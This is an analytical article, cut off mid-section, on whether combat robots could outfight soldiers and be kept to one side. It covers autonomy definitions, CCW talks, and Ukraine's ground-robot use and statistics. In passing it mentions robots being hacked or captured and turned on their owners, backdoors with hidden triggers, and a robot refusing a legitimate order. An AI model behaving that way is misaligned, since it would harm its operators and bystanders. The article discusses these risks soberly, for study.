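# Battlefield robots that fight alongside soldiers: whether they could outfight humans, and whether they can be kept to one side

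## What battlefield robots are and what the two worries claim

A combat robot is an uncrewed machine that carries a weapon or an explosive, whether or not a person steers it. Combat robots include tracked vehicles with machine guns, small aircraft that fly bombs into trenches, armed boats and fixed sentry guns. Armies have used such machines since the Second World War, and in Ukraine they now fight alongside infantry and sometimes replace it.

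People have two worries about battlefield robots. One is that robots will become better fighters than people. The other is that nobody can reliably make them serve only one side in a war, where a side means one party to the conflict and its allies. People often raise these worries together, but they are separate claims that need separate evidence, since how well a robot shoots doesn't determine how easy it is to steal.

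### Degrees of autonomy

A person steers and fires a remote-controlled robot over a radio, satellite or cable link. A soldier used a control unit to drive, aim and fire SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. A semi-autonomous robot performs some functions itself while a person selects the target. The US Air Force's Predator drone handled some of its own navigation, as Lin, Bekey and Abney noted in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), while its crew on the ground chose what to hit. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, an old example, is a small aircraft with a warhead in its body. It circles over an area until its receiver picks up a radar signal, then dives onto the transmitter without anyone approving that particular target.

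These labels are shorthand, because autonomy belongs to functions and a single machine has several. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe it as a spectrum that runs across moving, sensing, identifying and engaging. Who does what looks like this for the three machines above, with a landmine added for comparison:

| Machine | Moving | Finding | Selecting | Firing |
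|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWORDS | Person | Person, through its cameras | Person | Person |
| Predator | Partly the machine | Person, through its cameras | Person | Person |
| Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Anti-personnel landmine | Does not move | Pressure fuze | Pressure fuze: any sufficient weight | Pressure fuze |

A vehicle that steers itself through a wood but fires only when a soldier pulls the trigger is far more advanced than a mine, but the mine has more autonomy in the functions that kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", and PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, relied on that definition to distinguish autonomous weapons from remote-controlled ones. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous. The key point, according to an explainer by the Turkish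 outlet Anews, is that the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

### Why the definition is still in dispute

The most widely cited definition, from the US Department of Defense, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and criticize it as too broad. It covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radars, and landmines, all of which armies have had for decades. Read literally, it also covers attack dogs and human soldiers. Narrower definitions cover too little. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no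 fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. One writer can therefore report that autonomous weapons are decades old and another that none exist, even if they agree about what every machine in service can do.

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that states were also still divided on definitions after more than a decade of diplomatic talks. Some of the disagreement was over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded critics' objection that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon itself.

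On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on a text that characterises *lethal* autonomous weapons. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the text covers systems that can, without a human operator stepping in, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek press report, renders the same passage with "use of force" and no mention of death, so the exact scope is uncertain. Lundgren and Wood think even the version they quote is far too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

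The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the draft wording as "workable and principled", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained in Reuters's *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that states had diluted the text in the last hours. The convention's review conference in November then ended without a decision to negotiate binding rules, and government experts will continue working through 2027 and 2028. The agreed text is non-binding, comes from one forum and covers only lethal systems, and no definition has legal force.

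*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a diplomats' draft, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. A person always decides something, such as that the Harpy should attack radars, and over which valley. The machine selects the target in the sense that it determines which of the objects fitting the description it will hit.

### From the Goliath to the 2008 report

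The Soviet army sent radio-controlled tanks against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, each steered by a crew in a second tank some way behind. Germany's Goliath, which followed a few years later, was a knee-high tracked vehicle carrying at least 60 kilograms of explosive. A soldier with a control box steered it through a trailing cable to a tank or bunker, then blew it up along with the target. Lin, Bekey and Abney would not have called it a robot, because they define a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, and they exclude anything that depends entirely on its operator, such as a child's remote-controlled car. The Goliath is still relevant to whether robots can be kept to one side, because its command link was also its weak point, and an enemy soldier could stop it by cutting the cable.

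SWORDS reached Iraq in 2007, in very small numbers. Unarmed robots were already common there. News organisations reported that by that year the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs. In April 2008 reports appeared that the army had grounded the armed robots. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) describes conflicting accounts of what happened. According to early reports, the robots had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without any command. According to later ones, this had not happened, but the robots had malfunctioned during development and testing, before deployment. The full story had not come out when the paper was written, and the episode is weak evidence of anything except that the army was nervous about the robots.

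In a firmer case from the same months, a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14.

In this setting, Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, and his colleagues Bekey and Abney wrote their 2008 report, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. It was an early, lengthy statement of both the case for robot infantry and the case for alarm. They imagined robots clearing caves, holding streets under sniper fire and serving "even as the infantry frontlines". Such machines would not suffer from fatigue, lack of sleep or low morale, and each could do the work of many soldiers. They would also commit fewer atrocities, because they would feel no rage at the death of a comrade. They might even deter atrocities by others, because they would record everything.

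The report deliberately set robots a modest standard. They had to behave better than human soldiers, which is still far from behaving perfectly. The 2009 paper supports this with a US Army survey from Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical conduct.

The report's list of risks is equally long. It is unclear who is responsible when a robot kills someone unlawfully. Robots may malfunction, and an enemy may capture or hack them and turn them on their owners. Governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own people will die. Soldiers may stop trusting one another if the robot in their squad reports what they do. A robot might also refuse a legitimate order.

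The report contains little evidence that robots would fight well. It could hardly have contained more in 2008, when by its own account most military robots were "semi-autonomous at best". Its argument is based on human weaknesses that machines lack, such as panic, but a robot that cannot panic still has to be able to find a man behind a wall. The report's list of things that could go wrong has held up much better.

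### The argument in four steps

Put together, the two worries make an argument:

1. Robots will match or exceed human fighters.
2. Armies will therefore field them and give them more autonomy.
3. No reliable method makes them serve only one side.
4. So they endanger their owners, civilians and the limits on war.

The first premise is true only if robots can do what fighters do, and marksmanship is a small part of that. Infantry cross rubble, hold a position for weeks, search houses, take prisoners and improvise when the plan fails. The comparison also depends on which humans the robots are measured against and under what conditions, since a robot that wins on a test range may be useless in mud or when an enemy drowns out its radio signal (jamming). A robot may well beat people at some of these tasks and never at others, in which case there is no single answer to which is the better fighter.

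The "therefore" in the second premise is the weakest step in the argument. Armies use many things that fight worse than a soldier, such as the bomb-disposal robots in Iraq, because they are cheap or because no soldier dies when one is destroyed. So armies could field large numbers of robots even if the first premise is false.

Fielding robots also doesn't by itself lead to giving them more autonomy. An army could own 100,000 of them and still have a person control every trigger. The second half of the premise holds only if something pushes armies to remove that person, such as a radio link that the enemy keeps breaking, attacks too fast for human reactions, or a shortage of operators. Those pressures are real, but commanders also have a strong interest in weapons that reliably carry out their orders. Forecasts about military robots also have a poor record. Lin and colleagues listed Congress's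 demand that a third of US ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015 as one of the forces driving military robotics, but the army missed that target by a wide margin.

If "reliable" means perfect, the third premise is true but proves nothing, because rifles also get stolen, and soldiers sometimes desert or shoot their comrades by mistake. To support the argument, the premise has to claim that robots are harder to keep to one side than the people and weapons they replace, or that their failures are worse. There is a fair case that their failures are worse. A soldier who changes sides takes one rifle with him, but a flaw in software shared by 10,000 machines affects all of them, and an enemy who finds it may be able to use it everywhere at once.

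Much of the conclusion would still hold if the third premise were false, because only one of the three harms depends on it entirely. That harm is the danger to owners. The danger to civilians depends on it only partly, since a robot that serves one side flawlessly will also obey a commander who orders a massacre. The danger to the limits on war does not depend on it at all. If leaders start wars more readily once their own soldiers are safe, perfectly dependable robots would make that worse.

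### Four meanings of "serving only one side"

The third premise also runs together four questions, and a robot can pass any one of them while failing another.

Whom a robot attacks depends on whether it can tell friends, enemies and civilians apart, and then hit only the intended target. If it fails at either, it may hit its own side or civilians, even without enemy interference. As far as the reports show, the South African cannon was in its owners' hands and nobody had tampered with it.

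One of the two worries is takeover, in which someone gains command of a robot without its owner's permission. A robot that takes orders over a link will act on any order that passes its checks, whoever sent it. Its sensors and aim may work perfectly throughout the takeover.

One worry is that battlefield robots may not stay with the side that deploys them. They break down, run out of power and get stuck, often in places where the enemy reaches them first. Whoever picks one up may be able to repair it, rewire it and use it against its original side, or study it and build more. Even good encryption on the command link doesn't help against someone who can open the robot and replace its radio.

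The only allegiance involved in a remote-controlled vehicle is that of the soldier at the controls. Once software decides what to do in cases that no order covers, the machine has an allegiance of its own in a thin sense, which is that its behaviour tends to serve one side's aims or fails to. That tendency may not survive new circumstances, further training, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only on a particular trigger. Lin and colleagues warned in 2009 against the belief that robots do only what their programmers told them. They pointed out that teams write programs of millions of lines that no one member knows in full, and that if engineers could predict what a learning robot would learn, they would simply program it in.

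The answers to all four questions are plainest for the landmine. It attacks whoever steps on it. Once an ordinary mine is armed, nobody can command it, not even its owner. Anyone who can dig it up can use it, and soldiers have long lifted enemy mines and laid them again against the side that first laid them. It cannot change allegiance because it has none. Despite this, armies laid mines by the million, long before most states agreed to ban the anti-personnel kind.

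They could do so because they controlled the mine by other means, chiefly by choosing the ground, fencing it and marking it on a map. Where the maps were good and the front stayed put, this protected their own troops fairly well, though it did much less for the farmers who came back afterwards. The mine also has an advantage over any robot with a radio, because it can't receive orders and so an enemy can't send it forged ones. A link that lets the owner call a weapon back also gives the enemy something to attack, but without one nobody can call the weapon back. A mine can't be called back either, but it doesn't move, so the map of where it lies stays accurate.

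## How robots now fight beside and in place of soldiers in Ukraine

Ground robots in Ukraine support soldiers, team with them or substitute for them. In support, which accounts for nearly all their use, robots carry supplies, bring back the wounded or clear mines while soldiers do the fighting. In teaming, robots and infantry take part in the same attack. In substitution, which gets most of the headlines, a robot does a fighting job with no soldier on the spot, though someone farther back usually steers it.

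Aerial drones created the demand for all three. They watch the front day and night and attack almost anything that moves near it, so trucks have to stop well short of it. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites cases of soldiers who had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. A robot can cover that ground instead, and nobody dies if a drone hits it on the way in.

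### What the monthly totals count

Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, and the number rose every month to reach 31,398 in October. The monthly figures, listed in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026), add up to about 171,000 missions. Journalists have disagreed about what the robots were doing. The Deccan Herald described March's roughly 9,000 missions as the work of vehicles "equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons like rockets", which would mean nearly 300 robot attacks a day. Konyk (2026), in *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000 missions using ground robotic systems*, listed logistics and evacuation as well as combat.

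Some of the confusion started with the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, which changed how it described the March missions. It called them "combat and logistical" in *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), but by August it listed the March figure under "logistics and evacuation missions" in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). It kept the later wording in *Robots at work* (2026).

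The way the ministry collects the numbers supports the later wording. According to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026), in December 2025 the ministry added a tool for planning and reporting robots' supply and evacuation runs to DELTA, the army's digital system for tracking the battle. Units earn points for each verified run, which they can exchange for new equipment. Hubina's *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the vast majority of January's missions were logistics. The totals therefore count supply and evacuation runs and few, if any, armed missions.

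The best figure for the armed share comes from one unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of its robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The brigade has its own ground-robot battalion and a company that specialises in robot attacks, so its combat share is probably not below average. Applying 2 percent to October's total gives a very rough estimate of 600 armed missions along the whole front, or about 20 a day, which is far below 300 a day.

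Part of the growth in missions reflects better reporting. In November 2025, 67 units were using robots and the ministry counted a little over 2,900 missions. By about the end of May 2026, 230 units were reporting, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. Monthly missions per unit rose from about 43 to about 61, while the monthly total rose nearly fivefold. Some of the newly reporting units had presumably been using robots before they had a reason to log them.

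UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) gives a separate ministry count of nearly 168,000 ground-robot logistics missions from March to 1 October. That is well above the roughly 124,000 in the monthly series for the same months, perhaps because it includes reports not yet verified. Over the same period, aerial drone crews reported more than a million deliveries and more than three million strike missions. Aerial drones do most of the robotic killing in this war, and they also make more deliveries than ground robots.

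### Carrying, fetching and clearing

A typical supply robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms of ammunition, water, food or batteries over the last few kilometres, where conventional vehicles can no longer go. In October 2025, ground robots delivered nearly 300 tons to the whole army, according to commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian drones strike 77,000 Russian targets in October*. By January 2026, the 3rd Assault Brigade alone was reporting 300 tons a month, ten times what it had moved a year earlier.

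Deliveries of ground robots to Ukraine's armed forces exceeded orders in 2025, according to ArmyInform's *Exceeded 100% of the Armed Forces order* (2026). By August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots for the year, nearly twice the 2025 figure, and units had ordered nearly 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth through an online weapons market. Ukraine's stated aim is for robots to handle all frontline logistics, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026) reported.

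Evacuation is much further from that aim. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. Across the whole front, however, robots account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

Rescues are slow and can use up many robots. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a Bizon robot to fetch a wounded soldier because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours, took a hit from an FPV drone and briefly lost contact with its operators, but the soldier survived. Another soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre trip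 and brought him back. Bidochko thinks the rescue justified losing the six robots, since the alternative was to send rescue teams through the same ground repeatedly.

### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. Some of the ground vehicles watched the enemy, some cleared mines and others fired machine guns. No infantry went in with the machines, but Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, stresses that all of them needed human operators, who controlled them remotely. Bidochko credits Khartiia, a National Guard formation, with Ukraine's first fully robotic ground operation in late 2024, almost certainly the same attack. Ryan writes that FPV drones "apparently" supported the vehicles throughout, but does not say how much ground the attack gained. The attack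 is good evidence that Ukraine could coordinate such a force, but only weak evidence that the force could win.

The better-documented case is from the summer of 2025, also in the Kharkiv region. After losing soldiers trying to storm a Russian trench, the 3rd Assault Brigade sent several small robots, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosive. As the Deccan Herald describes the video, an aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear a path, one robot drove in and exploded, and the others stayed back and observed. Someone raised a cardboard surrender sign above the trench, and two Russian soldiers climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

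A pilot several miles behind the front controlled the machines. Mykola Zinkevych, the officer in charge, told CNN that his unit had taken the position "without a single shot being fired". The attack used no bullets, but it did use a bomb and an exploding robot. He also said it was the first time anyone had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko call that hard to corroborate in *'Robots don't bleed'*. There are also competing claims of a first. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* dates the likely first surrender to a ground robot to January 2026, when three Russians gave themselves up near Lyman. President Zelenskyy has praised the first capture of a position "exclusively by unmanned platforms", but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* noted that he did not say which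 operation he meant.

The video does show a surrender, and it allows an unusually direct comparison between robots and soldiers, because soldiers had already failed to take the same trench. But it shows a single success that the brigade chose to publish, and armies seldom release footage of their robots failing. The machines could not search or guard the two men, who had to walk to people who could. The robots also could not hold the trench for long. The Deccan Herald reports that after machines clear a position, soldiers must move in to hold it, or at least to change the batteries.

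Later attacks used heavier weapons. In February 2026 Russian troops were using a thick-walled school in Kupiansk as an ammunition store and a base for a drone team, and had hung nets over the windows to keep out Ukrainian drones. Andrii Kopach, who commands a Khartiia robot company, sent ground robots at night in a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones. The operators sat in a city far from the front and controlled them through radio relays. One robot fired thermobaric rockets, whose blast is especially destructive indoors, and drove the Russians back from the windows. Two others, one carrying more than 225 kilograms of explosives, drove up to or into the building and exploded. The stored ammunition went off and the school collapsed on at least nine soldiers. An aerial drone killed one soldier who crawled out.

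That account comes from Kopach. If it is right, the robots did something the aerial drones could not, since no small aircraft would have carried that much explosive past the nets. But the attack was a demolition, and nobody held the school afterward.

### The machine gun that held a position for 45 days

An attack lasts hours, but infantry spend most of their time holding ground. In late 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, said one robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Zinkevych said no soldier was there with it. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes the robot as remote-controlled.

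The robot also needed people to maintain and reload it every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko, and Kottasová and colleagues mention a recharge at the same interval. That makes about 22 service stops over 45 days. Each time, either the robot drove back, leaving the position empty, or somebody went out to it. The corps may have kept several soldiers out of a trench for six weeks, but it still needed a crew within reach.

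The corps is the only source for this claim, and its significance depends on how hard the Russians attacked. A machine gun that stops a few men from crossing a field is useful, but much less so than one that survives repeated assaults. Most robots fall far short of this record, lasting about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them, the Deccan Herald reports.

### Operation Vivaldi

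Vivaldi, a counteroffensive north of Lyman in the Donetsk region, was the largest Ukrainian operation to make heavy use of ground robots, and an example of teaming. The 3rd Army Corps revealed it in September 2026. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) reports that heavy bomber drones carried explosive robots over the front and set them down ten kilometres behind Russian lines. The robots therefore did not have to drive across open ground, where mines and drones destroy so many of them. They targeted Russian drone crews and their control posts. Other robots broke through obstacles. Some carried pairs of grenade launchers, which their operators fired at Russian positions before driving the vehicles into the fortifications and blowing them up.

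Artillery and aerial drones meanwhile struck command posts, river crossings and reserves, and electronic warfare units disrupted Russian drones. Then the infantry advanced. Andrii Biletskyi, the corps commander, said drones and robots had gone ahead to open the way. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reported that on 14 October he announced the end of the operation and put the gains at 277 square kilometres.

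Ryan accepts that the operation disrupted a planned Russian encirclement and probably stopped it. But nearly all the detail about the robots comes from the corps's own briefings and videos, and nobody outside the corps can say how much of the gain was due to the robots. Ryan interprets the videos as showing robots used alongside infantry, artillery and engineers in an ordinary combined attack.

The cargo figures support him. In Vivaldi, the best-known robot offensive of the war, robots flew or drove about 15,700 missions and delivered some 3,300 tons. Moving that tonnage would have taken 11,000 trips with a full load of 300 kilograms each, so roughly seven in ten missions, and probably more, carried cargo.

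### The attack by 28 robots

Two weeks after Vivaldi ended, robots may have replaced soldiers much more fully in a clash in the same sector, according to Russian sources. On 1 November 2026 the pro-Russian blogger Yuri Podolyaka circulated footage that he attributed to Russia's 3rd Motor Rifle Division. Four days later the channel Voyenny Osvedomitel published the footage and described 28 Ukrainian robots. It claimed that 18 carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to blow themselves up. A Ukrainian website working from Russian material dated the clash to 28 October.

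According to the Russian account, reconnaissance spotted the vehicles early, and FPV and munition-dropping drones then stopped the attack. Pro-Russian sources claimed that all 28 robots were knocked out. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent analysts, placed the footage in the Lyman sector, but only because the Russians had named a division that fights there. The Ukrainian command had confirmed nothing by 6 November. Defence24 said it was unclear exactly where the clash took place and whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones were involved.

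Some Ukrainian media were less careful. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) treated the attack as fact, said that no infantryman took part, and named a different Russian division. Russian bloggers had an obvious motive to report a victory but less reason to invent the size of the Ukrainian force, and Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* says they called the incident a worrying development. It's reasonable to believe that a large group of armed robots attacked and that many were lost, but their number, the outcome and the absence of infantry need better evidence.

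Nothing in the Russian description suggests that the robots chose their own targets. Remote operators presumably steered them, perhaps using an aerial drone to see the ground. If the Russian account is accurate, the largest robot assault yet recorded failed against cheap aircraft, just as an infantry assault might have. Ukraine would have lost about a thousandth of the robots it contracted for in 2026 and, if no infantry took part, no lives.

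### Russian robots and the count of losses

Russia also uses ground robots, but in smaller attacks. In March 2024, its troops supported assaults near Avdiivka with tracked vehicles carrying automatic grenade launchers, according to Focus's *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026). The same article reports no confirmed case of a Russian attack with dozens of armed robots at once. In autumn 2025, a Ukrainian drone crew spotted an armed Russian Kurier robot on flat ground close to Ukrainian positions near Pokrovsk, and drones destroyed it, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025). Russia's deputy defence minister has promised that all units that evacuate wounded soldiers will have robots for the task by the end of 2026, Vesti.ru reported.

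Ukraine's defence ministry says that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026. Фраза's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) gives the monthly figures, which stand here beside Ukraine's own supply and evacuation missions:

| Month, 2026 | Ukrainian robot missions | Russian robots hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
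| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,663 | 370 |
| July | 19,935 | 456 |
| August | 25,136 | 511 |
| September | 28,491 | 498 |
| October | 31,398 | 466 |

Units film each hit, and specialists at Brave1, a government body for defence technology, check the recordings. This makes the count more reliable than most wartime claims, but it is still one side's count of the other's losses. The Ukrainian General Staff's tally is much lower. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026) reported that on 3 May the General Staff listed 1,306 Russian ground robots destroyed since the invasion began in 2022. The ministry lists 1,191 for the first four months of 2026 alone. Either Russia lost very few robots before then, or the General Staff leaves out machines that were only disabled.

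Ukraine's monthly figures count robot missions but not losses, so they can't show how many robots are lost per delivery. The rescue that used up six machines was surely exceptional, but Bidochko reports that mines, drones, rifle fire, lost signals and rough ground all frequently destroy Ukrainian robots.

### What stops a ground robot

A ground robot is much slower and easier to see than a small quadcopter, but smaller and harder to spot than a truck. Writers reach opposite conclusions about how well it survives because some compare it with quadcopters and others with trucks. Crossing several kilometres of open land remains the most dangerous part of most missions.

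Operators see little because the robot's camera is close to the ground, where grass, rubble and rising ground block the view, so crews usually want a reconnaissance drone overhead to show them where they are. Communication and coordination also become harder in an attack with dozens of vehicles, according to Defence24. Hills and vegetation block radio signals near the ground even when no enemy is jamming them, though Kirichenko considers ground robots harder to jam than aerial drones.

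Weak communication links are one reason designers want robots to do more without an operator. In November 2026 Khartiia soldiers reported that a robot had driven itself nearly 20 kilometres in combat conditions. They had scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to follow the route and detect obstacles. It did not choose targets or fire. According to UA.News, the soldiers saw the most benefit in evacuating the wounded and in runs where the satellite link might fail.

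Armed robots have begun to take on slightly larger roles. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a machine-gun robot to Russian-held Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, where it drove ashore and fired on Russian positions. Its weapon had an AI-assisted aiming system, but Bidochko describes it as remotely operated. Zinkevych has as much reason as anyone to promote these machines, but he wants a human to make the final decision and doubts that AI could reliably tell friend from foe.

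Robot operations require trained people. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls trained operators a systemic need in *Machines instead of people*. Khartiia's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtyarov, told the Deccan Herald that results depend on how well commanders, staff and operators are trained. He said the robot attacks used new tactics but no fundamentally new technology.

### Can robots replace infantry?

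Zinkevych told CNN that he aimed to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026, and the Lowy Institute reports talk of replacing up to 80% later. Livingstone (2026) argues in *'We don't have infantry'* that a mix of drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery is already replacing infantry "in many cases".

Kirichenko disagrees. When small groups of Russians slip past Ukrainian positions into a town, he writes, soldiers have to clear the buildings and hold them. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, thinks robots already reduce casualties but cannot yet replace people on a large scale. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry.

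Much of this dispute is about what "replace" means. A great deal of an infantryman's work is carrying, and one robot with 250 kilograms of water and ammunition can do the job of perhaps ten soldiers with heavy packs without risking any of them. Zinkevych's figure of a third is therefore ambitious but not absurd if he means that fewer soldiers could keep a position going. But nothing from Lyptsi to Lyman supports the idea that robots could do what a rifle squad does inside a town. The 45-day machine gun comes closest, but it guarded a position that nobody had to search.

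The two camps also differ in whether they compare a robot with a soldier or with an empty trench. Livingstone reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of their authorised soldiers, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. The army often has no one to post on such a stretch, so a robot with a machine gun only has to be better than an empty trench, even if it fights worse than a soldier.

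Ukraine used robots and infantry together where it could choose. The 3rd Army Corps includes the company that took the trench in 2025 and the officer who wants to replace a third of the infantry with robots. When the corps set out to retake ground around Lyman, it still sent infantry in behind the robots.

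## What it would mean for a robot to outperform a human fighter

A machine can be better than a person at a task, at a mission or as part of a force. A task is a single skill, such as aiming, flying or reacting, and testers can measure it in seconds or hits. A mission is a whole job, such as taking a trench and holding it until relief arrives. A force is everything one side fields, and its worth depends on how much it achieves for the money it spends and the lives it loses.

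A robot can be better than a soldier at most of the tasks in a mission and still complete fewer missions. Suppose a mission consists of ten independent tasks, and failing any of them ruins it. A robot that performs nine of the tasks perfectly but succeeds at the tenth only half the time will complete 50% of its missions. A soldier who succeeds at each task 95% of the time will complete about 60%, because 0.95 to the tenth power is roughly 0.6.

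A robot's performance on a mission doesn't determine whether it would strengthen a force. A cheap robot can be worth having even if it fights worse than a soldier, while one that wins every engagement may be a bad choice if it costs so much that an army can afford only a few. Nearly all published contests between machines and people test individual tasks rather than missions or whole forces.

### The simulated dogfights of 2020

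In 2019 and 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, for which eight companies wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The programs fought dogfights, close-range duels in which each aircraft tries to get into position to shoot the other. Falco, written by the Maryland company Heron Systems, won the competition. On 20 August 2020 Falco fought an air force pilot with the call sign Banger, a weapons-school graduate with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. DARPA (2020) reported that Falco won all five fights. Banger flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset and never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

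Falco turned hard from the start of each fight and fired at steep angles in the brief moments when the other jet crossed its path. Aviation Week reported that DARPA's commentators credited it with "superhuman aiming ability", which it had developed over at least four billion training examples. When the trials began in late 2019, the programs had struggled to keep the aircraft flying.

The simulator gave Falco perfect information, as C4ISRNET noted. A pilot in a real dogfight has to find the other aircraft by eye or with sensors, and can lose it again. Falco may also have exploited a quirk that would help only in the simulator. Dan Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, warned that it might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact", Verdict reported.

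Aggressive flying is also easier to accept when nobody can die. Against the other programs, Falco recorded 213 kills and 16 losses. An air force might accept that ratio for an uncrewed jet but hesitate if each loss killed a pilot. So one of Falco's advantages depended on the losses an air force will accept, which is a question about the force as a whole and has little to do with flying.

Even a flawless win would have covered only a small part of air combat. DARPA started with dogfights because pilots have to master them before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defences, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the finalist teams. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that most air combat now takes place beyond visual range, with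 missiles and long-range sensors.

### AI in real fighter jets

In 2023, software flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft, in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* gives no score for these fights. They are evidence that software can control a fighter close to another aircraft, but not that it can beat a human pilot.

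The X-62A also flew in much easier conditions than it would in a war. It did not use real sensors or face jamming, and its opponents cooperated with the test, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot.

Engineers have since removed part of that help. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that detects and tracks other aircraft by their heat. Software used the sensor's data to steer the jet toward a crewed T-38 trainer, and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, reported these results in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company describes the T-38 as a target and does not claim that it fought back. Reaching a good position to attack 27 times doesn't show how the software would fare if the other pilot shot first.

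DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program flew a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet in July 2026. A test pilot stays in the cockpit and can take over with a switch (Smith, 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). These jets will be used to test several AI programs in flight together, including beyond visual range, with incomplete information about the enemy. In Europe, software trained in simulation has flown the Swedish Gripen E in trials of combat beyond visual range (Halldale, *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*). These trials bring testing closer to real air combat, but the announcements describe flights and intercepts and give no scores against human pilots.

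### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing is better evidence, because the aircraft are real and the scores are public. Human pilots fly FPV drones through a course of gates using live video from each drone's camera.

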